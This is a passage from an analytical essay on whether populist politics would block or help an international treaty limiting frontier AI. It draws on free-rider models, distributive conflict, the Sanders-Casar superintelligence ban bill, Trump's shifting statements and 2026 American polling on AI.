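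Company leaders have made the suspicion easier to hold by asking for international rules. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, contrasted Trump's speech with the plans of Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to ask the UN for oversight. At the Security Council, Altman called for common standards for measuring what frontier AI can do, and Amodei called for systems that would let states evaluate and verify it, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Leaders might ask for such rules because they expect to profit from them or because they fear their own technology, and voters cannot tell which. A populist can therefore present the requests as proof that the rules would serve the companies, although they don't prove it. The Trump administration is open to the same suspicion, since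 it objected to entrenching incumbents in February 2026 but had negotiated its own accord with six of the industry's largest companies by the end of September.

### Trust in technocrats

In 2017 the law professor Eric Posner argued more broadly that international law depends on public trust in rule by technocrats, and that a series of international crises had shaken that trust. Most people never read a treaty and could not easily judge one if they did. They accept treaties because they assume that the specialists who wrote them are competent and on their side. If people stop believing this, a treaty loses much of its support even though its text and benefits have not changed.

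Posner's argument applies even if populists don't win office. In the United States, a minority of senators can block a treaty, so a fairly small decline in public trust could matter if it were concentrated in the right states. An AI treaty would require a great deal of trust, because hardly anyone outside the companies and the testing institutes could tell whether 10²⁴ operations was a sensible limit or whether a safety test that a model failed was fair.

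However, trust may not be why the public accepted past treaties. Many agreements probably lasted because no politician campaigned against them. If so, a technical treaty could survive in a distrustful country for as long as nobody made it an issue. An AI treaty would probably become an issue, since AI already affects people's jobs and comes up in election campaigns.

### Populism or nationalism

The three mechanisms would work differently in a populist who was not a nationalist. Such a person would dismiss a warning from the country's own safety institute as readily as one from the UN, because experts run both. A nationalist with no quarrel with elites would trust the national institute but might reject the UN's panel as foreign. Similarly, populists object to inspectors because they are unelected officials, as domestic regulators are, while nationalists object because they come from abroad.

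Gains to foreigners are a nationalist concern. The United States has far more AI computing power than China, so an American nationalist could oppose a freeze simply because the country that is ahead has more to lose. Pevehouse accepts that a non-populist nationalist leader would feel the same. He thinks populism adds suspicion about who gains at home and a belief that deals made by elites are illegitimate.

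Populists with a different host ideology have sometimes wanted more from international institutions. In the 1970s developing countries used the UN to demand a New International Economic Order, with better terms of trade and more control over multinational companies. Pevehouse cites an argument that left-wing populism helped to drive this campaign. Governments can also oppose a UN role in AI without being populist. In November 2026 a UN committee voted by 79 to 57 for a draft resolution affirming the organisation's role in discussions of civilian AI. Both the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), even though the Union's own members have given powers to common institutions.

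### Refusal, weak compliance or exit

None of the mechanisms clearly predicts what a populist government will do about a treaty. Aslam, in *Mandate Inflation*, finds that populist leaders may withdraw from international arrangements, renegotiate or obstruct them, comply selectively, or stay in while publicly defying them. He compares Trump's "America First" politics, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, and Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán's disputes with the Union. In each case, leaders treated a vote as giving them much wider authority to challenge outside constraints than voters had literally given. Aslam does not claim that the public accepted this broad reading of the vote or that the rhetoric alone caused the policies.

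If populists dislike delegation, they should refuse treaties with strong inspectorates and tolerate those with weak ones. The American endorsement of the New Delhi declaration fits this prediction. The two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement fit it badly, because that agreement lets countries choose their own targets and so limits their sovereignty little. Resistance to information predicts weak compliance, because a government that does not mind criticism has less reason to keep its promises. Anger about who gains could lead to renegotiation as easily as to exit, since a government can ask for a better share.

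A government hostile to an AI treaty might do more damage by staying in than by leaving. If it withdrew from the superintelligence treaty, the other members would at least have a warning, and it would have to give up its chips. If the United States or China stayed on the Executive Council, it could veto inspections of its own territory while its companies trained AI systems without restriction.

Pevehouse and Mark Copelovitch have argued that populist leaders still make international deals but prefer bilateral ones, in which they keep more control and delegate less. The AI dialogue that Trump's administration announced with China is bilateral, though not binding. By this reasoning, populism is a serious obstacle to a global treaty with a strong central body but a smaller one to a pact between two governments. A pact between the United States and China would cover most of the computing power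 that matters for frontier AI.

### Treaties that a legislature has ratified

When an elected legislature ratifies a treaty, the treaty's limits are no longer simply rules made abroad, because the voters' own representatives have approved them. This answers much of the sovereigntist case. The American requirement of a two-thirds Senate vote is a harder test than most domestic laws have to pass. Voters can also reverse the decision to join an agreement. Americans twice elected a president who had promised to leave the Paris Agreement, and the country left both times.

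Populists may be unmoved by this. The sovereigntist objection is about which institutions decide, so a proper vote in the right one can meet it. Populists object to the people inside those institutions, and someone who believes that a corrupt elite controls the legislature will not be reassured by its vote for a treaty.

Sovereigntists still have a strong objection to agreements whose terms the legislature did not approve. The Senate never voted on the Paris Agreement, for example. And when a treaty lets an international body change its terms later, the legislature approves a procedure without knowing what rules it will produce. Legislatures also delegate rulemaking to domestic agencies, but they can overrule an agency with an ordinary law.

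The argument about binding future voters has less force, because it would count against every lasting commitment between states. Another government will accept limits on its own AI only if it expects the limits on its rival to outlast the next election. The arms control agreements that American diplomats defended in October 2025 depend on the same expectation. A sovereigntist could consistently accept a treaty if its terms were fixed, a legislature had approved it and a later government could leave it, but reject one that created a body with power to make new rules.

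However, fixed terms suit AI poorly. Scher and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, if legislatures took two years to approve a new threshold, developers could by then reach the prohibited level of ability with a ninth of the compute originally needed. Someone would have to revise the limit faster than that, and sovereigntists object most to a body with the power to do so.

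## The case that rivalry and interests, not populism, block agreements

In July 1997 the United States Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or spare developing countries from new commitments. Few of those senators were populists. In 1998 Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol, which set binding emission targets for rich countries, but it never asked the Senate to approve the treaty.

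People who think populism is a minor obstacle argue that governments normally avoid commitments when their own country, or a powerful group within it, would lose out while others benefited. On this view, an agreement to limit frontier AI would fail even if no populist held office.

### Free riding and the self-enforcing treaty

No authority above states enforces treaties the way states enforce contracts between companies. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, the economist Scott Barrett (1994) therefore asked which treaties could last if states joined and stayed only when they benefited from doing so. *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (Kolstad 2014) describes a version of the model that needs only arithmetic.

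Suppose ten equal states share a problem. Acting on it costs a state 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3. If all ten act, each gets 30 in benefits and nets 20, but a state that acts alone gets only 3 and has a net loss of 7. Each state therefore does best when the others act and it does nothing.

| States acting | Net gain to each state that acts | Gain to each state that does not |
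|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 9 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 20 | – |

Now suppose some of the states form a treaty group whose members act together only if they gain from it. A group of four is stable. If one member left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop, and the state that left would get nothing instead of 2. A fifth state has no reason to join, because it gets 12 outside and would get 5 inside.

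A treaty among all ten would lose members until only four remained. Any member could leave and collect 27 instead of 20, because the other nine would still find it worthwhile to act. The four members and six free riders would together gain 80, compared with 200 under full cooperation.

The size of the stable group is the cost of acting divided by the benefit to each state, rounded up. Here that is 10 divided by 3, which rounds up to four states. If the benefit rises to 6, a group of only two is stable, and the ten states together get 100 out of a possible 500. All ten take part only when full cooperation is worth little to them. If the benefit falls to 1.1, for example, the stable group includes all ten, but full cooperation is worth only 1 to each.

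Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, called it a "depressing result" that cooperation is often hardest where it would do the most good. When the gains from cooperation are large, deterring free riders takes stiff penalties, but these usually also hurt the countries that impose them, so the threat is hard to believe. Trade restrictions worked for the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, partly because members worried that production would otherwise move to countries outside the treaty. Barrett doubted they would work for climate change, since making almost anything produces greenhouse gases.

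The theory may be too pessimistic. In laboratory games, people contribute to a common good more often than pure self-interest predicts. Kolstad reports an experiment by Charness and colleagues in which each of two players could get 7 by cheating a cooperative partner. Players chose to cooperate 15 per cent of the time when mutual cooperation paid 4 each, and 70 per cent of the time when it paid 6 each. Cooperation rose as the gains from it grew, the reverse of Barrett's pattern for treaties. But these players were individuals acting for themselves, while a government that gives something up for foreigners has to answer to its own voters.

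### How populism could change the calculation

The ten-state example assumes that every government, whoever leads it, puts its own country first, so a leader who promises to do that doesn't change the result. Populism can make a difference only by changing the numbers in the example.

Populism could break up a treaty by raising the sovereignty cost, the freedom of decision a state gives up by joining. If one of the four members elects a government that counts foreign inspections as a further cost of 3, that state's net benefit falls from 2 to −1 and it leaves. Among equal states the treaty could survive, because one of the six outsiders would rather join and net 2 than let it collapse and get nothing. For frontier AI, however, no other country could replace the United States or China.

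The expectation that a partner will leave can do as much damage as its exit. Barrett notes that two patient states can sustain full cooperation through repeated dealings, because each can stop if the other cheats, but that three or more may not be able to. Suppose two states each pay 10 a year to act, and each state's action gives both of them 6. Both net 2 a year while the deal lasts. A state that secretly stops gets 6 in the first year and nothing afterwards, because its partner stops too.

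If both states think the deal has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each year, keeping it is worth an expected 20 in total, far more than the 6 from cheating. If they put the chance at 60 per cent, keeping it is worth only 5, and cheating is the better choice. The break-even point is two-thirds. A government with no populists in it could therefore cheat because it fears that an election in the other country will end the deal. In this example, the temptation to cheat comes from rivalry, but whether the two states give in to it could depend on populism.

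### Why good compliance can mean little

One answer to the pessimists is that states mostly keep the treaties they sign. By the mid-1990s a number of scholars had concluded that states did so with little attention to enforcement. These scholars inferred that it was best to treat breaches as management problems and help the state concerned rather than punish it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, largely accepted that states comply with treaties but rejected the inference that they are therefore cooperating much. States choose what to promise, and they often promise little more than they already planned to do. Downs and colleagues measure a treaty's depth by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. A treaty that banned training runs a million times larger than any company was planning would have perfect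 compliance but no depth.

Free riding can therefore occur even in a treaty that every state has joined and none has broken. Barrett describes how governments that negotiate by consensus all take part but promise too little. A state that finds a deeper treaty too burdensome can also withdraw lawfully, which does not count as a violation.

Shallow treaties make the effect of populism harder to measure. If a populist government complies with a shallow treaty, that is weak evidence that it would accept a deep one. If it leaves, the burden of the commitments is unlikely to be the whole reason, because they require so little. The record of AI diplomacy has the same weakness, since the declarations that both the United States and China have endorsed require almost nothing of either.

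### Winners and losers at home

Free-rider models treat a country as a single actor with one set of costs and benefits. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that this misdescribes climate politics. They explain it mainly by distributive conflict, the struggle within a country between those who gain from a policy and those who lose. A carbon tax, for example, helps a wind turbine maker and hurts a coal town. In their view, whether a government adopts one depends mainly on which side is stronger at home, and much less on what other governments do.

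Aklin and Mildenberger tested the free-rider model against the history of climate policy, using quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials and other insiders. They reasoned that if fear of free riders drove policy, governments would match one another's efforts and do little until an agreement restrained the free riders. They found only weak support for both predictions. Finland, for instance, introduced a carbon tax in 1990, two years before the first global climate treaty.

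Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* that standard models make neither prediction, so the tests could not count against those models. The ten-state example supports this, because a state outside the group is 7 worse off if it acts, however many others are acting, and so has no reason to match them. Only the group's members make their effort depend on one another's. In more complex models, a state may even do less as others do more, because the others have already dealt with the worst of the damage.

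A free rider may still contribute something. In a standard model of public goods by Bergstrom and colleagues, which Kolstad summarises, self-interested people usually provide some of the good without any agreement, but less than would be best for everyone. So Finland's tax is compatible with free riding if Finland would have cut emissions further as part of a worldwide deal.

Aklin and Mildenberger defended their position in a rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023). Kennard and Schnakenberg seem right that a lack of matching cannot refute the free-rider model. But a model that fits so many patterns of behaviour gets little support from any one of them. A government that does too little may be free riding, giving in to its coal industry, or both. In its 1997 resolution, for example, the Senate objected both to other countries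 escaping the burden and to the harm at home.

Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. Few wanted their country to cut emissions only if others did, but many supported economic sanctions against polluters. If governments free ride, voters are probably not forcing them to, and might even tolerate some of the penalties that Barrett thought governments would hesitate to impose.

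Populism can matter more in Aklin and Mildenberger's account than in the free-rider model, because a populist can organise the losers from a policy and tell them that an elite arranged their loss. But the conflict starts with the losses and would remain without populism. A coal company can lobby against a treaty without a populist's help, and people in a coal town would be angry about losing their jobs even if they trusted the officials responsible.

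The two accounts also imply different remedies. If free riding is the problem, negotiators need penalties for states that stay out or cheat. If distributive conflict is the problem, a government needs a winning coalition at home, and foreign penalties will help only if they strengthen that coalition. Companies that sell chips or build data centres would be among the obvious losers from a treaty that capped AI training. Workers who expect AI to replace them might gain, so a populist who spoke for them could support the treaty.

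### Why the leading AI powers might not sign

Anton Leicht made an interest-based argument about AI in early 2025, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*. He thinks no major power wants an agreement that the others could accept. In his view, many advocates are therefore wrong to treat AI governance as a coordination problem, in which a clever enough design would satisfy everyone.

He argues that the United States needs little from other countries. It has most of the leading developers and controls a major part of the chip supply chain, and if Americans wanted stricter rules, their own legislatures could pass them. Washington also had no domestic standard that it wanted other countries to copy. China could not lead an agreement instead, because the United States would not join one and would distrust countries that did. Smaller powers had neither the leverage nor the expertise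 to constrain the United States and China, which would suspect them of trying to catch up.

Verification is another obstacle. Inspectors might need access to a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) or to records of its training, and both governments increasingly regard these as strategic secrets. Researchers have made progress on the technology for checking compliance, but Leicht doubts that a suspicious government would trust the result.

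AI is also developing so fast that governments keep changing their minds about what it is for, and each change can undo a bargain. Leicht's example is the European Union's AI Act, which began as technical consumer regulation. When AI became a prominent economic and security issue, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, reopened earlier compromises and nearly let the law fail. An international negotiation that began with deepfakes could similarly end up being about military power.

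Most, but not all, of this would apply under any American president. Leicht also blames a shift in American foreign policy, from leadership that supported NATO and the World Trade Organization to a refusal to make even small concessions to allies. The country's underlying interests changed much less than its policy. A later administration with the same companies and the same rival might therefore be more willing to bargain, so even in Leicht's account, it matters who holds office.

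Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, reached a similar conclusion in 2026. Like Leicht, it argued that the United States has no incentive to constrain its industry by treaty and that China cannot accept outside access to model weights. Its analysis cites Leicht on a related point and resembles Leicht's so closely that the two should not count as independent evidence.

Chatham House gives more weight to companies. It cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud firms would spend $527 billion on capital investment in 2026, while the European Union had allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing its AI Act. Regulators with so little money often have to rely on what developers tell them about their own models. A government in that position could sign a treaty in good faith and still be unable to tell whether its companies were obeying it.

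Chatham House comes closest to blaming populism when it discusses trust. It says that confidence in governments, media and scientific institutions is falling, and that people increasingly treat expertise as partisan. Without a shared view of the risks, it argues, states cannot agree on limits or on whether someone has broken them. Populists exploit and add to this distrust, but Chatham House also blames fragmented media, underfunded regulators and companies that keep their test results private.

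### Agreements after a crisis

Leicht still expects states to reach agreements, after a shock that suddenly aligns their interests, and expects those agreements to deal narrowly with whatever caused the shock. His model is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The naval arms race continued for four years after the First World War despite its cost, and ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more ships. For AI, the trigger might be a cyberattack, a rogue group acquiring a dangerous system, or a race that had become too expensive for those leading it. Chatham House likewise thinks that a durable system may emerge only when inaction is clearly worse for governments than coordination.

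National leaders would probably negotiate such a deal in a hurry, with whatever advisers they could find. Leicht warns that the Treaty of Versailles was negotiated under similar conditions. He therefore wants researchers to prepare short proposals that leaders could adopt in parts at a late-night summit, and to brief countries that might mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar. The draft treaty prohibiting superintelligence would be hard to adopt in parts because its main provisions depend on one another.

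Some of Leicht's premises now look dated. The American and Chinese leaders' talks in the autumn of 2026 make it harder to argue that top officials do not take AI seriously. The two countries' new channel for AI incidents also weakens his claim that the United States needs nothing from others on AI, because a prompt warning of an accident in a Chinese laboratory would have to come from China.

His point about verification has held up better, since neither government has publicly accepted foreign inspections or a limit on its own models. The talks were also bilateral, narrow and led from the top, much as he predicted. They followed several incidents involving AI agents earlier in the year, but the timing alone does not show that the incidents prompted them.

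The administration announced its AI dialogue with China in the same month as Trump's "globalist scheme" speech, which suggests that a government can use anti-globalist language and still talk to a rival when it sees an advantage. The dialogue is much weaker evidence that such a government would accept a binding agreement, because talking requires almost nothing of either side and is easy to abandon.

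The historical case for waiting is also incomplete, because Leicht picks crises that produced agreements, and crises can pass without one. COVID-19 harmed every country at once, yet governments struggled to cooperate against it in 2020. A crisis may raise the benefit of acting for every state, but in the ten-state example a higher benefit only shrinks the stable group. A crisis helps more if it makes acting worthwhile for a state regardless of what others do.

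Agreements prompted by a crisis can also be short-lived. Leicht's most useful precedent is the 2015 deal that restricted Iran's nuclear programme. China and Russia supported it along with the United States, and Iran mostly complied. Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. Many Republicans who were not populists had also opposed the deal, so populism does not fully explain the withdrawal, but aligned interests among the great powers did not keep the United States in the deal after a new president was elected.

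### National and private rules first

If a treaty has to wait, governments could use the time to regulate at home. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball argues that there is "currently no path" to global governance of advanced AI and that countries have a right to decide how to use it, short of catastrophic harm. He wants the United States to build domestic institutions that other countries could copy, so that it is ready if a brief chance for cooperation comes.

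Under Ball's scheme, a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and AI developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. Certification would protect a developer from lawsuits over harm that users caused by misusing its models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball prefers competing private regulators to a single government agency, partly because he expects them to adopt new technology faster and to be harder for interest groups to capture.

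Developers might all choose the most lenient regulator. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every company that regulator had certified would lose its legal protection. Careful developers would then have reason to avoid a regulator with careless clients. Ball also argues that private bodies work across borders more easily than governments do, so an American auditor might one day certify companies in several countries without a treaty.

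Such a system could make a later agreement easier by giving inspectors tested methods and companies practice at being audited. It would do little about rivalry in the meantime. An American developer passing an audit would give a Chinese competitor no reason to slow down, and a developer that disliked the standards could stay out. The liability protection that attracts companies would also be hard to defend to voters who already think the industry writes its own rules.

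## The case that populist anger could carry an agreement

Many voters already distrust the AI industry. In September 2026, 74 per cent of American adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Populists need a corrupt elite to oppose, but that elite need not be diplomats or UN officials. A populist who casts the people who run OpenAI and Google as the elite can demand a treaty that restrains them.

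Anger at AI companies would widen what Putnam calls the "win-set", the range of deals that a legislature would approve. It might also discourage a president from leaving a treaty later. A president can defend leaving the Paris Agreement as a way to free coal miners from restrictions, but leaving an AI treaty would lift restrictions on some of the least trusted executives in the country.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

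In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a ban on superintelligence to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders said the future could not be left to a few oligarchs and that "the American people and people throughout the world" must determine it. That argument is populist by Mudde's definition, but the people it appeals to include those outside the United States.

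The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would also commit the United States to pursuing international agreements and using export controls to prevent anyone from building superintelligence anywhere. The new department would work on those agreements with the State Department, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

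Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would impose the pause anyway, so American companies would stop first and diplomats would then try to persuade other countries to do the same. Congress can tell a president to seek a treaty, but it cannot make him negotiate well or make China sign.

The bill's definition of superintelligence would also complicate negotiations. It covers any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which today's leading models arguably already do. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues covers only AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A government could easily support one ban and reject the other.

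Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, but it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). It has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress (Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked for a more modest and more international measure, an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

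### Conservative critics and the cross-party declaration

Some of the AI industry's most prominent critics on the right come from Donald Trump's movement. In October 2025, his former chief strategist, Steve Bannon, joined other public figures in calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ...", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, organised the statement.

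The institute also helped coordinate *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) the following March. Its endorsers include Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, but also Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. They warn of power passing to "unaccountable institutions and their machines" and say AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them.

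A committed populist might object to parts of the declaration. The signatories would lift the proposed prohibition on superintelligence only when scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public strongly supported it, so experts would share the decision with the people. Several endorsers, such as Rice and the billionaire Richard Branson, belong to the kind of elite that populists usually attack. The declaration does not mention a treaty.

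The coalition may be weaker than its list of names suggests. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, endorsed the declaration and its prohibition. Six months later, when Sanders and Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence, he praised them for taking the subject seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He was more open to an international deal, and in an opinion article that September he urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach one that was "enforceable, verifiable".

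Elected Republicans have mostly kept to domestic rules. *A Populist Backlash Over AI is Brewing in America* (Lissner, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, Katie Britt and Marsha Blackburn have demanded tougher regulation than Trump wants. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on protecting families from harmful companion chatbots. A politician can support all of this without wanting any limit on what China or the United States may build.

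The most direct call for a treaty came in June 2026, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay by Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in a technology that could overpower its own security forces. States in the agreement would ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter anyone else from building it.

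Miotti's argument is about security, and little of it is populist. He cites the alliance of Bannon and Rice as evidence that support for a prohibition is broader than politicians realise, but the prohibition they endorsed could be national or international. He also concedes there is "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation".

### Opposition to data centres

Popular anger about AI has had its clearest practical effects in fights over data centres. In a survey of 1,330 American citizens in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49 per cent opposed a new data centre in their area and 21 per cent supported one. Of all respondents, 31 per cent were strongly opposed. Local opponents have blocked several large projects in Arizona. In Georgia, concern about electricity costs helped Democrats win their first seats on the state's utility regulator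 since 2007.

Lissner, a foreign policy specialist, encountered the same anger when she met more than 300 Americans in late 2025 to ask about their country's role in the world. They wanted to discuss AI instead, and complained of rising electricity bills, constant noise and data centres that brought few permanent jobs. This opposition crosses party lines. Sanders and DeSantis have both campaigned against data centres, and Sanders and Bannon have united on the issue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

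These protesters might support a treaty that capped computing power, because it would mean fewer large data centres, but those worried about their electricity bills would also get what they want if the company built in another state or country. A treaty would need them to care about data centres in China that will never affect their bills.

A bill that Sanders drafted in March 2026, and announced with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, partly connects populist anger to international regulation of AI. It would halt the construction of data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. It would also restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without AI safety laws, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*. This would give foreign governments a reason to regulate AI even without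 a treaty. China would have less reason than most, because it is building its own chip industry.

### Trump's changes of position

Sanders and Bannon do not conduct American diplomacy. Trump does, and his statements about AI and international control have varied considerably.

In a September 2025 speech to the UN General Assembly, Trump attacked "destructive globalism" but also said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention bans biological weapons but has no inspection body, and for more than two decades the United States had opposed adding a formal system to verify compliance. The New American, a magazine on the sovereigntist right, complained in *Trump Pushes UN-Backed AI System to Enforce Bioweapons Ban* that the idea clashed with Trump's rhetoric.

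Specialists disagreed about how seriously to take Trump's proposal to use AI to verify compliance with the bioweapons convention. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) pointed out that he spent less than two minutes on the subject and offered little substance. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urged the convention's members to stop analysing the details and use the opening. The proposal put no limits on AI itself, but it shows that an anti-globalist president can propose more international verification than his predecessors would accept.

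A year later, on 14 September 2026, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). He told reporters that month that "we can put guardrails", but that "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). At the UN on 22 September, he said that people who had once predicted death from global warming were now predicting it from AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*).

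That comparison is a populist argument too. For Sanders, the companies are the elite, and the people need protection from them. Trump placed those who warn about AI in the same elite as climate scientists, and offered the people growth. In the same speech he refused to "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution", as quoted in Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Populism has too little content of its own to decide between these positions, so the same distrust of elites can support either one.

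In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). After meeting Xi that month, he spoke of "joint guardrails". On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed to be managed carefully but added, "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

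These positions are more consistent than they sound. Trump never said what the guardrails would be, and he never offered to slow American companies or let an outside body supervise them. In about two months he went from talking about a hoax to talking about a manageable risk, and nothing suggests that his supporters minded. So he seems free to change what he says about AI. He has not tried to accept a binding limit, so it is unknown whether he could do that as easily.

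If Trump did want a deal with Xi, he could probably win over voters who would reject the same text from a president they distrusted. Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has built a campaign on this possibility. It targets about a dozen people who might persuade Trump to co-lead an American-Chinese AI treaty, so it relies far more on elite coordination than on public anger.

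A leader's promises are also less credible when he is free to change course. In the earlier two-state example, a state does better by cheating if the deal's chance of surviving each year is below two-thirds. China's government might well put the chance below that if the agreement depended on one man's current opinion. Public anger at AI companies could raise that estimate, but only if it was strong enough to make leaving the agreement unpopular.

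### What Americans tell pollsters

In the five national polls from 2026 that Hendrix compared, between 55 and 77 per cent of Americans said that AI is moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The table gives three of these polls, along with questions about particular rules. Two of the sources, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) and Future of Life Institute's *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026), come from organisations that favour regulation.

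| Pollster and date | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News/YouGov, September 2026 | 2,051 adults | What should American AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down, 37% keep the current pace, 7% speed up |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down developing powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or move faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% move faster |
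| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Same poll | Should companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the United States developing too fast, not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% not fast enough |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Which of two policies do you prefer? | Mandatory standards beat no regulation 78–8 and a ban on more powerful systems 66–21. A temporary ban beat no regulation 63–17. |
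| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 likely voters | Should superintelligence be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe, and strong public support? | 69% agree, 9% disagree |

Poll results depend heavily on how the question is worded. CBS and Quinnipiac polled within about ten days of each other, but the share who wanted companies to slow down or stop was 22 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll, a gap too large for sampling error to explain. Quinnipiac offered a pause "until their safety can be evaluated", which sounds temporary and gives a reason. The CBS question didn't suggest that a slowdown would be temporary or give a reason for one.

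The same caution applies to a ban on superintelligence. The 69 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's poll were responding to a prohibition that could be lifted under certain conditions. When the AI Policy Institute made people choose, they preferred safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by three to one. The public therefore seems closer to the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed, which would let companies keep training models that pass inspection, than to Miotti's prohibition. Even so, more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence just before the November midterm elections, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

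Republicans are less worried than Democrats, but the gap varies by poll. AP-NORC found that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the CBS poll, 68 per cent of Democrats and 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop. Since a treaty needs 67 votes in the Senate, the Republican figures matter more than the national average.

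#### Support for a treaty

The questions in the table don't cover whether the United States should accept limits in a treaty. Someone who wants Congress to impose safety standards could still object to Chinese inspectors, or to an international body that could change the standards later. A more relevant University of Maryland survey, published in August 2025, found that majorities of both Republicans and Democrats favoured five domestic proposals for regulating AI and an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a human decision. But people who support banning a weapon may still want their own country to have the best general-purpose AI.

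In another survey, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked who should determine the development of advanced AI. The three most popular choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with technology companies fourth. If that is right, many Americans who distrust the industry do not distrust experts or foreigners, so their anger is not really populist. That would help a treaty that relied on an international scientific panel, although nobody had yet campaigned against such a panel at the time of the survey.

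#### Support and salience

A politician also has to consider how many people would decide their vote on the issue, which political scientists call its salience. Suppose a senator has 1,000 constituents, of whom 700 favour an AI treaty and 300 oppose it. If 5 per cent of the supporters and 15 per cent of the opponents would decide their vote on the treaty, she gains 35 votes by backing it and loses 45. She would therefore do better to oppose the treaty, even though 70 per cent of her constituents favour it.

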